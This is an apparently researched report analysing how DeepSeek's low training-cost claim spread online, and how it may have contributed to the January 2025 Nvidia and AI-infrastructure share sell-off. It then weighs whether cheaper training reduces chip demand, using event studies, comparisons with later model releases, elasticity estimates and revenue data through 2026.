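| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Outside response, compared with normal | Peak R₀ |
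|---|---|---|---|
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

The main finding is that a group can respond strongly to outside news without spreading it much among its members. The two activist groups reacted almost equally to the news, but supporters of AI kept the conversation going longer and reached a later, higher peak. Computer scientists and geneticists also responded almost equally to outside news, but the topic could spread by itself only among the computer scientists. The economists' reaction was far above their normal level, but they passed the news on to one another only weakly. AI researchers had the smallest jump of the six groups in the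 table, which would make sense if many of them already knew about DeepSeek.

Huynh and colleagues found that engagement rose slightly after R1's release on 20 January in four groups: AI research, general AI interest, computer science and engineering. Groups further from the subject stayed largely flat until 27 January. In all but one of the groups with reliable estimates, engagement peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January. Since each user counted for 24 hours after posting, the busiest 24 hours of posting ran roughly from the middle of 27 January to the middle of 28 January. So the sell-off was already in the news when most groups began to discuss DeepSeek.

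The study has some weaknesses as evidence about the cost figure. A search for the company's name cannot separate posts about training costs from posts about the app, censorship or share prices. The sample leans towards prominent accounts, and Emanuel's essay spread mainly on X. The model includes only one burst of outside news, on 27 January, so it treats the earlier reaction to R1 as spreading within the groups. The researchers warn that it overestimates the number of participants, by a factor of 2.39 in one group, and that this may inflate R₀. But the two-stage pattern is visible in the dates of the posts, so it doesn't depend on the model.

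### Why it took a month

R1 came out 25 days after V3, and the sell-off followed a week later. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1's release on 20 January and its "market recognition" on 27 January as separate events in a calendar of AI releases.

The Christmas holidays are the weakest explanation. They may have reduced V3's readership in its first week, but they don't explain why the figure still wasn't news in mid-January, or why it took another week after R1's release to become news.

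R1 was better placed than V3 to attract the public. It competed with OpenAI's o1, and people could try it free in an app. It also showed its reasoning before answering, which Taboga notes was unusual at the time; o1's reasoning was hidden. Someone with no technical training could watch R1 check its work and judge the result. Nobody seems to have measured how much this mattered, so the explanation is only plausible.

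The low price probably meant more to businesses and investors. Customers could check DeepSeek's prices by paying them, but nobody outside the company could check all of its training costs. Because R1 was open-weight, other companies could rent chips and offer it too. Taboga points out that this tied the price of using R1 to the cost of renting hardware. The low price made a cheap training run easier to believe, although it did not prove that the model had cost little to train.

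All of these advantages were in place by 20 January, so they help to explain why R1 drew attention that V3 had not, but not why the market took another week to react. Taboga, drawing on market commentary, attributes the delay to the time it took for outside analyses and data on the app's adoption to circulate. People needed time to test the model, and investors could take the App Store ranking as a sign of demand without understanding the paper. The ranking partly reflected the publicity, though, since news coverage leads people to download an app.

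Emanuel's essay fits the timing best. He wrote it after the start of the last trading session before the sell-off, and it spread while the market was closed. Unlike DeepSeek's paper, it made an argument about what cheaper training might do to Nvidia's profits. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, called the essay a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever", according to MarketWatch.

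The evidence for that much influence is thin, and much of it, including the readership figures, comes from Emanuel. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse* reports that he also suggested many of the readers in San Jose were Nvidia employees who then sold their shares, but he offered no trading records to support this. The app's rise and the wider press coverage came in the same few days, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects from his.

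The version that reached most people was also simpler than the one he wrote. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* contrasted his thesis that DeepSeek was one proof Nvidia could face real competition with Monday's headlines that DeepSeek alone had upended the industry. The essay had 1,500 simultaneous readers on Saturday night, not counting those who used an archived copy after the traffic crashed his site. Brown's thread reached a far larger audience, with 13 million views.

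## What happened to share prices, and was the cost figure the reason?

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The worst losses were at companies that sell computing power or the electricity to run it, so investors seem to have concluded that AI might need less of both. The claim that DeepSeek had trained its model cheaply very likely helped persuade them. But R1's low price supported the same conclusion, and most investors learned of both within a few days. The available studies do not separate their effects, so nobody knows how much of the fall the $5.6 million figure caused.

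### The losses on 27 January

Nvidia closed at $118.42, down from $142.62 the Friday before, according to the data service StatMuse. Investors traded about 819 million of its shares, three and a half times as many as on Friday. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap, biggest one-day loss* called the day Nvidia's worst since 16 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic.

The loss was more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had also set, in September 2024. These dollar records partly reflect how large the company had become. In percentage terms, the January fall was a little under twice the 9% fall in September. According to The Edge Singapore, Nvidia accounted for eight of the ten largest one-day losses of market value in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

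The closing figures in the table come from an Associated Press report in the Milwaukee Independent, a Reuters report in Dawn, *AI Stock Rout* by Hansen and Alpert (2025), NBC DFW, and Taboga.

| Company | Main connection with AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity for data centres | −28.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Nuclear power for data centres | −20.8% |
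| Marvell | Data-centre chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | AI and networking chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Data centres, partner in Stargate | −14% |
| SoftBank | Investor in Stargate | −8.3% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7% |
| Alphabet | Own models and data centres | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's backer, data centres | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Data centres, investor in Anthropic | +0.2% |
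| Meta | Own open-weight models | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | Own open-weight models | +2.9% |
| Apple | AI features on its devices | +3.3% |

The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 3.1%. Even so, most S&P 500 stocks rose (351, according to the Associated Press), and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which gives the technology giants less weight, gained 0.7%. The Philadelphia index of chip companies lost 9.2%, its largest fall since March 2020. Nukta's *US tech shares recover some losses from steep DeepSeek selloff* put the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI at more than $1 trillion.

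Some of the money went into safer assets. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.62% to 4.52%, which means their prices rose. Delevingne and Indyk, in *China's AI drive hits tech stocks, boosts safe havens*, reported sharp gains for the yen and the Swiss franc.

### Why the published numbers differ

Some outlets put Nvidia's loss at $589 billion and others at $593 billion because they used different closing prices. NBC DFW gave $118.58, 16 cents higher than StatMuse's price. Nvidia had about 24.5 billion shares, so 16 cents a share comes to $3.9 billion, which accounts for the gap between $589 billion and the $592.7 billion that Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters. The different closing prices also explain why Hoskins and Edwards, in *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock*, put Nvidia's gain the next day at 8.8% when most outlets had 8.9%. The lower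 price is probably right, since it fits both the daily record and Reuters' figure, but the difference doesn't affect the argument about causes.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* wrongly gave Nvidia's opening price on Monday as $142.02, which is close to Friday's closing price and may be a miscopy of it. The shares opened at $124.80, already down 12.5%. Almost three-quarters of the day's loss therefore happened before regular trading began, so most of the selling pressure built up over the weekend and early on Monday.

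Other discrepancies arise because reports quoted prices at different times of day. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported Broadcom down more than 19% and Oracle down about 15% in mid-afternoon. Both recovered slightly before the close.

### A partial rebound

Nvidia rose 8.9% on Tuesday, regaining 44% of Monday's loss. The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 each regained more than 60% of the points they had lost. Other chipmakers did much worse, and the chip index gained only 1.1%, about a ninth of Monday's loss, according to The Star's *Nasdaq ends higher, tech shares recover from sell-off* (2025). Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025) reported that technology shares in Europe were still falling.

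Nvidia's rebound did not last. The shares ended the week at $120.07 and closed at $116.66 on Monday 3 February, below their price on the day of the crash. Mellon's *Global Macro Views* attributed the end of the wider market's recovery to the tariffs on Mexico, Canada and China that President Trump announced on Saturday 1 February. The tariffs can only partly explain Nvidia's fall, because the shares had already lost 84% of Tuesday's gain by Friday. Investors may have expected the tariffs, but they had also had a week to think about DeepSeek and were still not willing to pay the pre-crash price.

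### What an event study adds

A share can fall because of news about its company or because the whole market is falling. An event study tries to separate the two. The researcher uses prices from an earlier period to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then uses that estimate to predict the share's return on the day of the event. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and predicted returns.

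One widely used version, the Fama-French three-factor model, predicts returns from three movements in the wider market:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × market + s × size + h × value)

R is the share's return above that of short-term government debt, and "market" is the same quantity for the whole market. "Size" is the gap in returns between small and large companies. "Value" is the gap in returns between companies whose shares are cheap relative to the assets in their accounts and those whose shares are expensive. The other letters are estimated for each share from its past returns. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%, and the other terms are zero. If the market falls 1.5%, the share's predicted return is −2.25%. If the share actually falls 17%, its abnormal return is the difference, −14.75%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several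 days.

In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), Yue Zhao, an accounting researcher at Singapore Management University, applied this method to R1's release. Zhao studied the six trading days from 21 to 28 January to test whether companies that might use generative AI gained from the arrival of a free and capable model.

Zhao searched the transcripts of companies' calls with investors in 2023 and 2024 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". Of 3,474 American companies, 733 mentioned at least one, and Zhao counted these as highly exposed to the technology. The sample did not include AI developers or hardware makers. The highly exposed companies earned about 1.2% more in abnormal returns than the others, after adjustments for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics.

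Yue Zhao examined the suppliers separately. These were seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, plus makers of computers and electronic equipment. Their average cumulative abnormal return was −4.6%. Suppliers that had talked about generative AI before R1 did worse than those that had not.

The 4.6% comes from the July 2025 version of the study. The abstract of the finished dissertation, *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (Zhao, 2026), repeats the 1.2% and reports negative abnormal returns for AI providers and hardware suppliers, but doesn't give their size. *Silicon Disruption*, a 2025 event study, offers minor support because it also found a significant negative reaction in American chip shares.

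The 1.2% is a difference between two groups of potential users, while the 4.6% is the suppliers' own average abnormal return. The suppliers' figure is far smaller than Nvidia's 17% because it includes many hardware companies with little AI business. The six days also include two rallies in Nvidia's shares, which rose 4.4% on 22 January, the day after the Stargate announcement, and 8.9% on 28 January.

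Zhao ran several checks on the result for users. Companies that had talked about tariffs showed no comparable gain, and neither did the highly exposed companies in the six trading days before the release. The advantage continued to grow for about a month, which makes a brief wave of enthusiasm a less likely explanation. In later calls with investors, the exposed companies were more likely to say they were adopting DeepSeek's models or similar ones.

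Still, all the returns come from the same six days. If investors moved money from hardware into software that week for some other reason, the exposed companies would have gained too, although the adjustment for industry removes part of this problem. Zhao also multiplied the 1.2% by the exposed companies' combined value of $16.7 trillion to estimate a gain of about $200 billion. That is probably too high, because Zhao found a stronger effect in smaller companies, and large companies make up most of the $16.7 trillion.

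Zhao's explanation is that these companies could now use a good model cheaply and run it on their own machines, without sending confidential data to a supplier. Companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect gained more, as one would expect from this explanation. Neither benefit depends on what DeepSeek spent on training, so a company that downloaded R1 would have saved the same amount if training had cost $500 million.

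### Why the training cost is a plausible cause

The best evidence that the cost figure caused share prices to fall is that chipmakers lost far more than companies that develop models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, lost only 2.1%, and Meta gained. If investors had mainly feared a new Chinese competitor to OpenAI, the model developers should have lost more than the chipmakers, because DeepSeek does not sell chips and had used Nvidia's.

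The power companies' losses are even harder to explain by competition. Vistra generates electricity, and its shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected AI data centres to buy a lot of it. A better Chinese chatbot threatens Vistra only if the world needs fewer data centres, or less power for each one. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies made this connection on the day, writing in a note quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *DeepSeek's AI Model Just Upended the White-Hot US Power Market* that DeepSeek put the large forecasts for US electricity demand in question. According to the bank, AI made up about 75% of the demand in most forecasts to 2035. Duke Energy and Southern, utilities that earn most of their money at regulated prices, ended the day higher.

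Losses among investment funds were divided in the same way. Hansen and Alpert reported that the largest fund of AI companies lost 2.7%, a fund of chip companies lost 9.8%, and a fund of uranium and nuclear companies lost 11.1%, about four times as much as the AI fund.

Many people who explained the fall at the time mentioned training costs. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research company Morningstar, told Hansen and Alpert that DeepSeek's "materially lower training costs" had made investors doubt the billions that American companies were spending. Tom's Hardware linked the losses to V3's low count of GPU hours compared with Meta's Llama. An AFP report at RTHK, *US stocks bounce after AI rout, Nasdaq closes higher* (2025), gave $5.6 million as the cost of "developing" the model and compared it with the billions spent by American companies. Analysts at the financial firm Cantor thought the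 market was wrong and advised clients to buy Nvidia, but they too attributed the fall to fear that demand for computing would drop, and in particular that spending on GPUs had peaked.

Explanations of this kind are weaker evidence than they look, because journalists have to explain a market fall within hours and pick a reason from the day's news without asking the people who sold. The explanations also varied. Carew and colleagues opened by reporting that DeepSeek had launched a free assistant that the company said used less data at a fraction of the cost of existing services. They did not cite the cost of training in that opening.

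A model that is cheap to run would hurt the same companies as a model that is cheap to train, because AI companies need chips and electricity both to train a model and to answer its users' questions. R1's prices were under 4% of those for OpenAI's o1-preview, which suggested that each answer might need much less computing than investors had assumed. The pattern of losses is therefore good evidence that investors lowered their expectations for computing demand, but it doesn't show whether they were reacting to the cost of training or the cost of running the model.

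### What else could have moved the market

The timing suggests that the $5.576 million figure was not enough on its own to cause the crash. DeepSeek published it on 26 December, and in an efficient market, where prices quickly reflect all public information, it should have moved Nvidia's shares that week. Hansen and Alpert noted that several other large chip shares were roughly flat over the month before the crash. R1's release on 20 January also had no visible negative effect at first. Nvidia closed at $140.83 the next day and at $147.22 on 23 January, helped by the Stargate announcement, before losing 3.1% on Friday the 24th.

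One reply is that a published figure moves prices only when enough investors read it and see what it might mean. By the weekend of 25 January, many more people knew about the cost figure, and R1 had made it look more important. In December it was the cost of a good chatbot, but by late January it seemed to be the cost of matching OpenAI's best reasoning model, even though the money had paid for training V3, not R1. On this account, the figure contributed to the move in share prices, but only in combination with later news.

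The effect of the cost figure on share prices is hard to separate from that of other news that arrived with it. A single paragraph of McKenna's report covers the cost of under $6 million, R1's scores against o1 and the app's first place in Apple's store. Someone who sold Nvidia shares that morning could have been reacting to any of these, to the price of the service, or just to other people's selling.

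High share prices had left the market vulnerable. Nvidia had gained 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, NBC DFW reported. Rick Meckler of the investment firm Cherry Lane told Reuters, in a report carried by The Star, that parts of the technology market were ready for a sell-off and that DeepSeek "provided the excuse for it". Morningstar's valuation fits this view. Its analysts valued an Nvidia share at $130 both before and after the news. By that measure, the shares were about 10% too expensive on Friday and 9% too cheap on Monday, so more than half of the fall brought the price down to Morningstar's estimate.

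Earlier gains also help to predict which shares fell. Vistra and Constellation had been among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024. But the best performer, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, had risen 340% and was down only 7% by mid-afternoon on Monday. If high prices alone had caused the losses, Palantir should have been among the heaviest losers. It seems more likely that high prices made the losses larger, while the news about computing determined which companies suffered most of them.

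Earnings season, when companies publish quarterly results, is a weaker explanation for the fall in share prices. Taboga lists it as a complication, though Apple and Microsoft were not due to report until later in the week. Nervousness about their results might have made investors quicker to sell, but it does not explain why power companies' shares suddenly fell by a fifth or more.

Tariffs were also in the news, and investors had worried for weeks that they would raise inflation. But Nvidia had already opened down 12.5% on Monday when Trump said, late that day, that he planned tariffs on imported chips. His remark may have held back other chipmakers on Tuesday. Zhao's check on companies that had discussed tariffs is another reason to doubt that trade policy drove the market that week, at least for the companies in the main sample.

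### Comparing R1 with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4

In principle, a later release could help separate the effect of low cost from the effect of Chinese competition. The ideal test would be another Chinese model that was about as capable as its American rivals but wasn't claimed to be cheap. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, comes fairly close. It ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of model performance. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, K3 used many tokens to reach an answer, so running the whole set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's model.

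Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, set the two market reactions side by side:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
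| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

The indices fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but the heaviest losses shifted from companies that supply computing to Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that depend on selling their own models. Until K3 appeared, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and MiniMax had the only open-weight model that could take images and video directly. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models, but they have other large businesses, and none of them lost more than 1.3%.

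In Taboga's interpretation, investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs and K3 as news of another serious competitor. This supports the view that investors' fear in January 2025 was about cost. K3 was a strong Chinese model without a low-cost claim, and Nvidia lost about a quarter as much after its release as it had after R1's. Alphabet, which develops its own models, lost more than it had in January 2025, and Meta, which had risen then, fell 5.2%.

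The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Taboga points out. Both windows fell in an earnings season. In July 2026 chip shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Either could account for some or all of Nvidia's 4.6% fall. Good news may also have offset part of the reaction to a release, so Taboga warns against treating the observed falls as upper limits on a release's effect. The figures are raw price changes, not adjusted for market movements as they would be in an event study. The first window also covers only one day of trading, while the second covers two.

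Zhipu's 35.1% fall, the most striking number, has no counterpart in January 2025 because Taboga has no share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax from that month. There is therefore no way to tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. The difference in which companies lost most partly reflects whose shares investors could sell at the time.

By July 2026 investors had also spent eighteen months watching chip sales grow after the DeepSeek scare, so a second claim of very cheap training might not have moved Nvidia's share price by anything like 17%. The reaction to DeepSeek's own V4 in April 2026 suggests as much, as it was subdued even though the company was far better known than in January 2025. Share prices respond to surprises, and investors already knew that DeepSeek could build a capable model with modest means.

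V3's release in December 2024 is a third case. Chip shares hardly moved, although the cost figure was the same as in the following January. There was no reasoning model to compete with o1, and the release drew little public attention. Together with K3, this suggests that neither a low training cost nor a strong Chinese model was enough on its own to cause a fall as large as January's. This interpretation rests on a few episodes that differ in many ways. Estimating the effect of the cost claim would require releases that were alike in everything else, and no such set exists.

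The market's reaction in January 2025 looks unusual compared with its reaction to other model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* ranked companies by how closely their shares moved with growth in the use of AI models. Around releases from the leading developers, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. A strong new model is usually good news for companies whose fortunes follow AI use. But R1 was bad news for the companies that supply the computing, and its low cost is the obvious possible explanation.

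### Was it because the model was open?

R1 was also open-weight, unlike most leading American models, which may have worried investors regardless of what it cost to train. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied this difference across 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, looking mainly at bonds. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise when people have less reason to save, either because they expect to be much richer in future or because they think there may be no future to save for.

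Björkegren measured how bond yields moved, relative to their trend, from 15 trading days before each AI model release to 15 days after. The yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference was statistically significant and did not depend on any one model. Model performance did not explain it, and among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference.

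This result does little to explain the crash of 27 January. The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain part of the result, and is hard to distinguish from the trend in five-day windows. On the day of the crash, the ten-year yield fell by 0.10 percentage points as frightened investors bought bonds, the opposite of the average pattern for open models. The results for shares are weaker still. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of these differences were not statistically significant. For the S&P 500, the gap shrank to about zero once Björkegren added the releases of 2025.

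Treating the bond results as effects of the releases also assumes that developers choose release dates independently of anything else that moves interest rates. That is hard to check with 47 releases, many of them close together. Björkegren offers several possible explanations for the results, from faster expected growth to more borrowing by companies that want to run open models themselves, without choosing between them. The study sorted models by whether people could download them, not by training cost, so it doesn't show how investors would have reacted to an equally open R1 that had been expensive to train.

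## Does cheaper training mean that fewer chips are sold?

Chip sales grew after January 2025. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was more than two and a half times its revenue in the quarter to April 2025, and the largest technology companies invested about three times as much in 2026 as in 2024. Anyone who sold Nvidia shares expecting its sales to fall was wrong about the sales. More efficient training may have contributed to the growth in sales, but its effect is hard to isolate because AI models also became much more useful over the same period.

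### Why cheap training looked bad for Nvidia

Forecasts of chip sales depended on an assumption about how much computation it takes to train a model about as good as the best available. DeepSeek appeared to have trained one with about a tenth of that amount, and it had published its methods, so others could do the same. If developers built only the models they had already planned, they would need far fewer chips, and their planned spending was too high. Taboga describes this as news about the "production function" of AI, or how much a given quantity of chips can produce. Willison, repeating the doubtful 45-fold estimate of V3's training efficiency, called it "bad news if you are selling GPUs".

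A developer might keep buying chips anyway to stay ahead of its rivals. The pessimists could reply that the lead would not last. If training costs fall 4x a year, as Amodei guessed, a model that costs $100 million today will cost a rival $25 million in a year and about $6 million in two. The first developer would pay full price for a short lead before somebody gave away a similar model. Later evidence supports this part of the argument. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

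The argument probably overstates how much of the chip market depends on training leading models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, and those developers also need chips to answer users' questions. If only their training runs became ten times cheaper, total chip demand would therefore fall by much less than 90%. However, V3's design also made the finished model cheap to run, so investors could apply the same reasoning to the chips that serve users.

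### Why developers might spend the savings

The pessimists assumed that developers want a model of a given quality and will buy fewer chips when that model becomes cheaper to train. Amodei thought developers would spend at least as much as before and build a better model.

To illustrate this, he supposed that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A 2x compute multiplier would halve the cost of each result, so a developer could reach 60% for $50 million. Many of the multipliers that companies find are around 1.2x, but a few are around 10x. In his account, companies respond by spending more on training, because a more capable model is so valuable that only their finances limit them. He expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods that they lacked and still spend billions, but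 to get better models than they had planned. He called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling".

Suppose the pattern continues and a developer with $100 million finds a 10x multiplier. It can stay at 60% and spend only $10 million, or spend the full $100 million and reach 80%. Its choice depends on what the extra 20 points are worth. On this curve, a tenfold larger budget adds 20 points with or without the multiplier, so Amodei's prediction that companies will spend more holds only if the later points are worth more than the earlier ones.

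That is plausible, because a model that solves 80% of coding tasks may be able to take over whole projects that a 60% model keeps getting wrong. Amodei compared the effect of ten times the spending to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. But the claim does not follow from the scaling curve. It is a judgement about what customers will pay for, made by the head of a company that sells such models.

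On the day of the crash, Morningstar strategist Brian Colello said he believed that demand for GPUs still exceeded supply, in comments that Hansen and Alpert published. He expected technology companies to use slimmer models to do more with the same number of chips and to keep buying all they could. During a shortage, a drop in the computation needed first reduces the number of unfilled orders, and chip sales fall only if demand drops below supply.

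Other people used the Jevons paradox to extend the argument from companies that train models, which Amodei was writing about, to everyone who uses them. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines made energy from coal cheaper, so people used more coal. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, describes how people apply this idea to AI, arguing that as the technology gets cheaper, more people use it and it spreads through the economy. Existing users can also give it longer and harder tasks.

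### How fast does demand have to grow?

Both sides accept that people will want more AI as it gets cheaper, but they disagree about how much more. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, set out the condition for the Jevons paradox. Total spending is price times quantity. When the price falls, spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If the elasticity is constant, a tenfold fall in price changes spending by this factor:

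spending after ÷ spending before = 10^(elasticity − 1)

Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on chips and get 100 units of AI capability, at $1 billion each. New methods then cut the cost of a unit to $100 million.

- If demand grows twentyfold, to 2,000 units, companies spend $200 billion, and chip sales double.
- If demand grows fivefold, to 500 units, they spend $50 billion, and chip sales halve.

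Demand grows a lot in both cases, so even if cheap AI will be popular, that does not settle whether fewer chips are sold. The table gives the results for a range of elasticities.

| Elasticity | Growth in demand | Yearly spending on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | $32 billion |
| 0.7 | 5 times | $50 billion |
| 1.0 | 10 times | $100 billion |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | $126 billion |
| 1.3 | 20 times | $200 billion |

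The example assumes that chips themselves cost the same as before, so the number sold changes in line with spending.

Efficiency was already improving before DeepSeek. If costs fall 4x a year, as Amodei estimated, demand for capability has to quadruple each year to keep chip sales level. Nvidia's sales had been growing fast, so if his estimate is about right, demand must have been more than quadrupling each year. V3 was a reason to change a forecast only if it showed that costs were falling faster than the forecast assumed, and Amodei thought it didn't. An investor who disagreed with him still had to estimate how much demand would rise as costs fell before deciding whether to buy or sell.

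### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Several hosting companies often offer the same open-weight model at different prices. The researchers compared these offers day by day to measure how usage responded to price while the model's quality stayed the same.

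A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this is misleading because better models cost more and also attract more users. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and the strictest version gave 1.11, with a margin of error of about 0.4. By itself, that estimate is too imprecise to show whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

It also overstates the elasticity for the whole market. When a customer moves to a cheaper host, that host gains the usage another host loses, so the move doesn't increase the total need for chips. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not be customers' choice. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the market-wide elasticity is probably well below 1 in the short run, which is evidence against the Jevons paradox over days or weeks. They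 left open a larger effect over years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responded weakly to price. Businesses paid high prices for models they trusted with important work, while hobbyists looked for cheap ones. But the study found signs of the Jevons paradox for some very cheap, fast models, which developers built into so many products that total use rose sharply.

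Demirer and colleagues found other evidence that fits Amodei's account better. The lowest price of a model at the level of GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025, because they had moved to better models. On a scale based on Artificial Analysis's tests, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year. Customers used much of the saving to get higher quality, as Amodei expected developers to do. But not all customers wanted the best model, since even at the 90th percentile the score was only about 0.6, when the best available model scored above 0.7.

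### Chip sales, investment and usage after January 2025

Taboga compares Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 with the same quarter of 2026. Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026 extend the series:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

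Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's third-quarter revenue. The company expected about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Revenue can rise through higher prices as well as higher chip sales, but computing capacity also grew. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, came from doing more agent work with each unit of computing. Companies were therefore buying much more computing power while using it more efficiently.

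The biggest buyers did not cut their investment either. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital expenditure by large technology companies at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. In January 2026, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest about $475 billion that year, according to Reinicke's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. By October, the four companies planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

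Only some of this money buys chips. Google said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Some of the servers contain chips that Google designs itself, so Nvidia receives only part of the 65%.

Usage grew fastest of all. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter, in tokens:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Share of those four |
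|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Total usage on OpenRouter rose 109-fold in eighteen months, but this overstates the growth of AI use in general because OpenRouter was also winning customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, were growing about tenfold a year, or about 32-fold in eighteen months. Tokens are also an inconsistent measure of demand for chips, because a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one.

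Epoch AI compared the growth in demand for tokens with growth in the number that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. It calculated the chips' output when running one large open-weight model, checked its calculations against 111 real tests, and estimated that capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year. If demand keeps growing tenfold a year, it will exceed supply. Epoch AI called the comparison highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that produce today's tokens.

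### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Taboga calls Nvidia's rising revenue the "Jevons paradox in practice". The figures are consistent with that, but revenue would also have risen if efficiency had reduced chip sales and something else had raised them by more.

A rise in spending after AI gets cheaper isn't enough to show the Jevons paradox, because better models may also have increased usage. Suppose the cost of AI falls tenfold and usage grows thirtyfold, so spending triples. Suppose also that models improved so much that usage would have grown sixfold even at the old price. The lower price then accounts for only a fivefold increase in usage, an elasticity of about 0.7. Without the efficiency gain, spending would have risen sixfold, so efficiency cut chip sales to half of what they would have been.

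Models improved in ways that increased demand. Taboga notes that reasoning models and agents both raised the tokens needed per task. The timing also suggests that agents mattered. OpenRouter's traffic grew 14-fold in the year after R1's release and then nearly eightfold in the next six months, a much faster pace. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans attributes the computing shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand for AI in software development.

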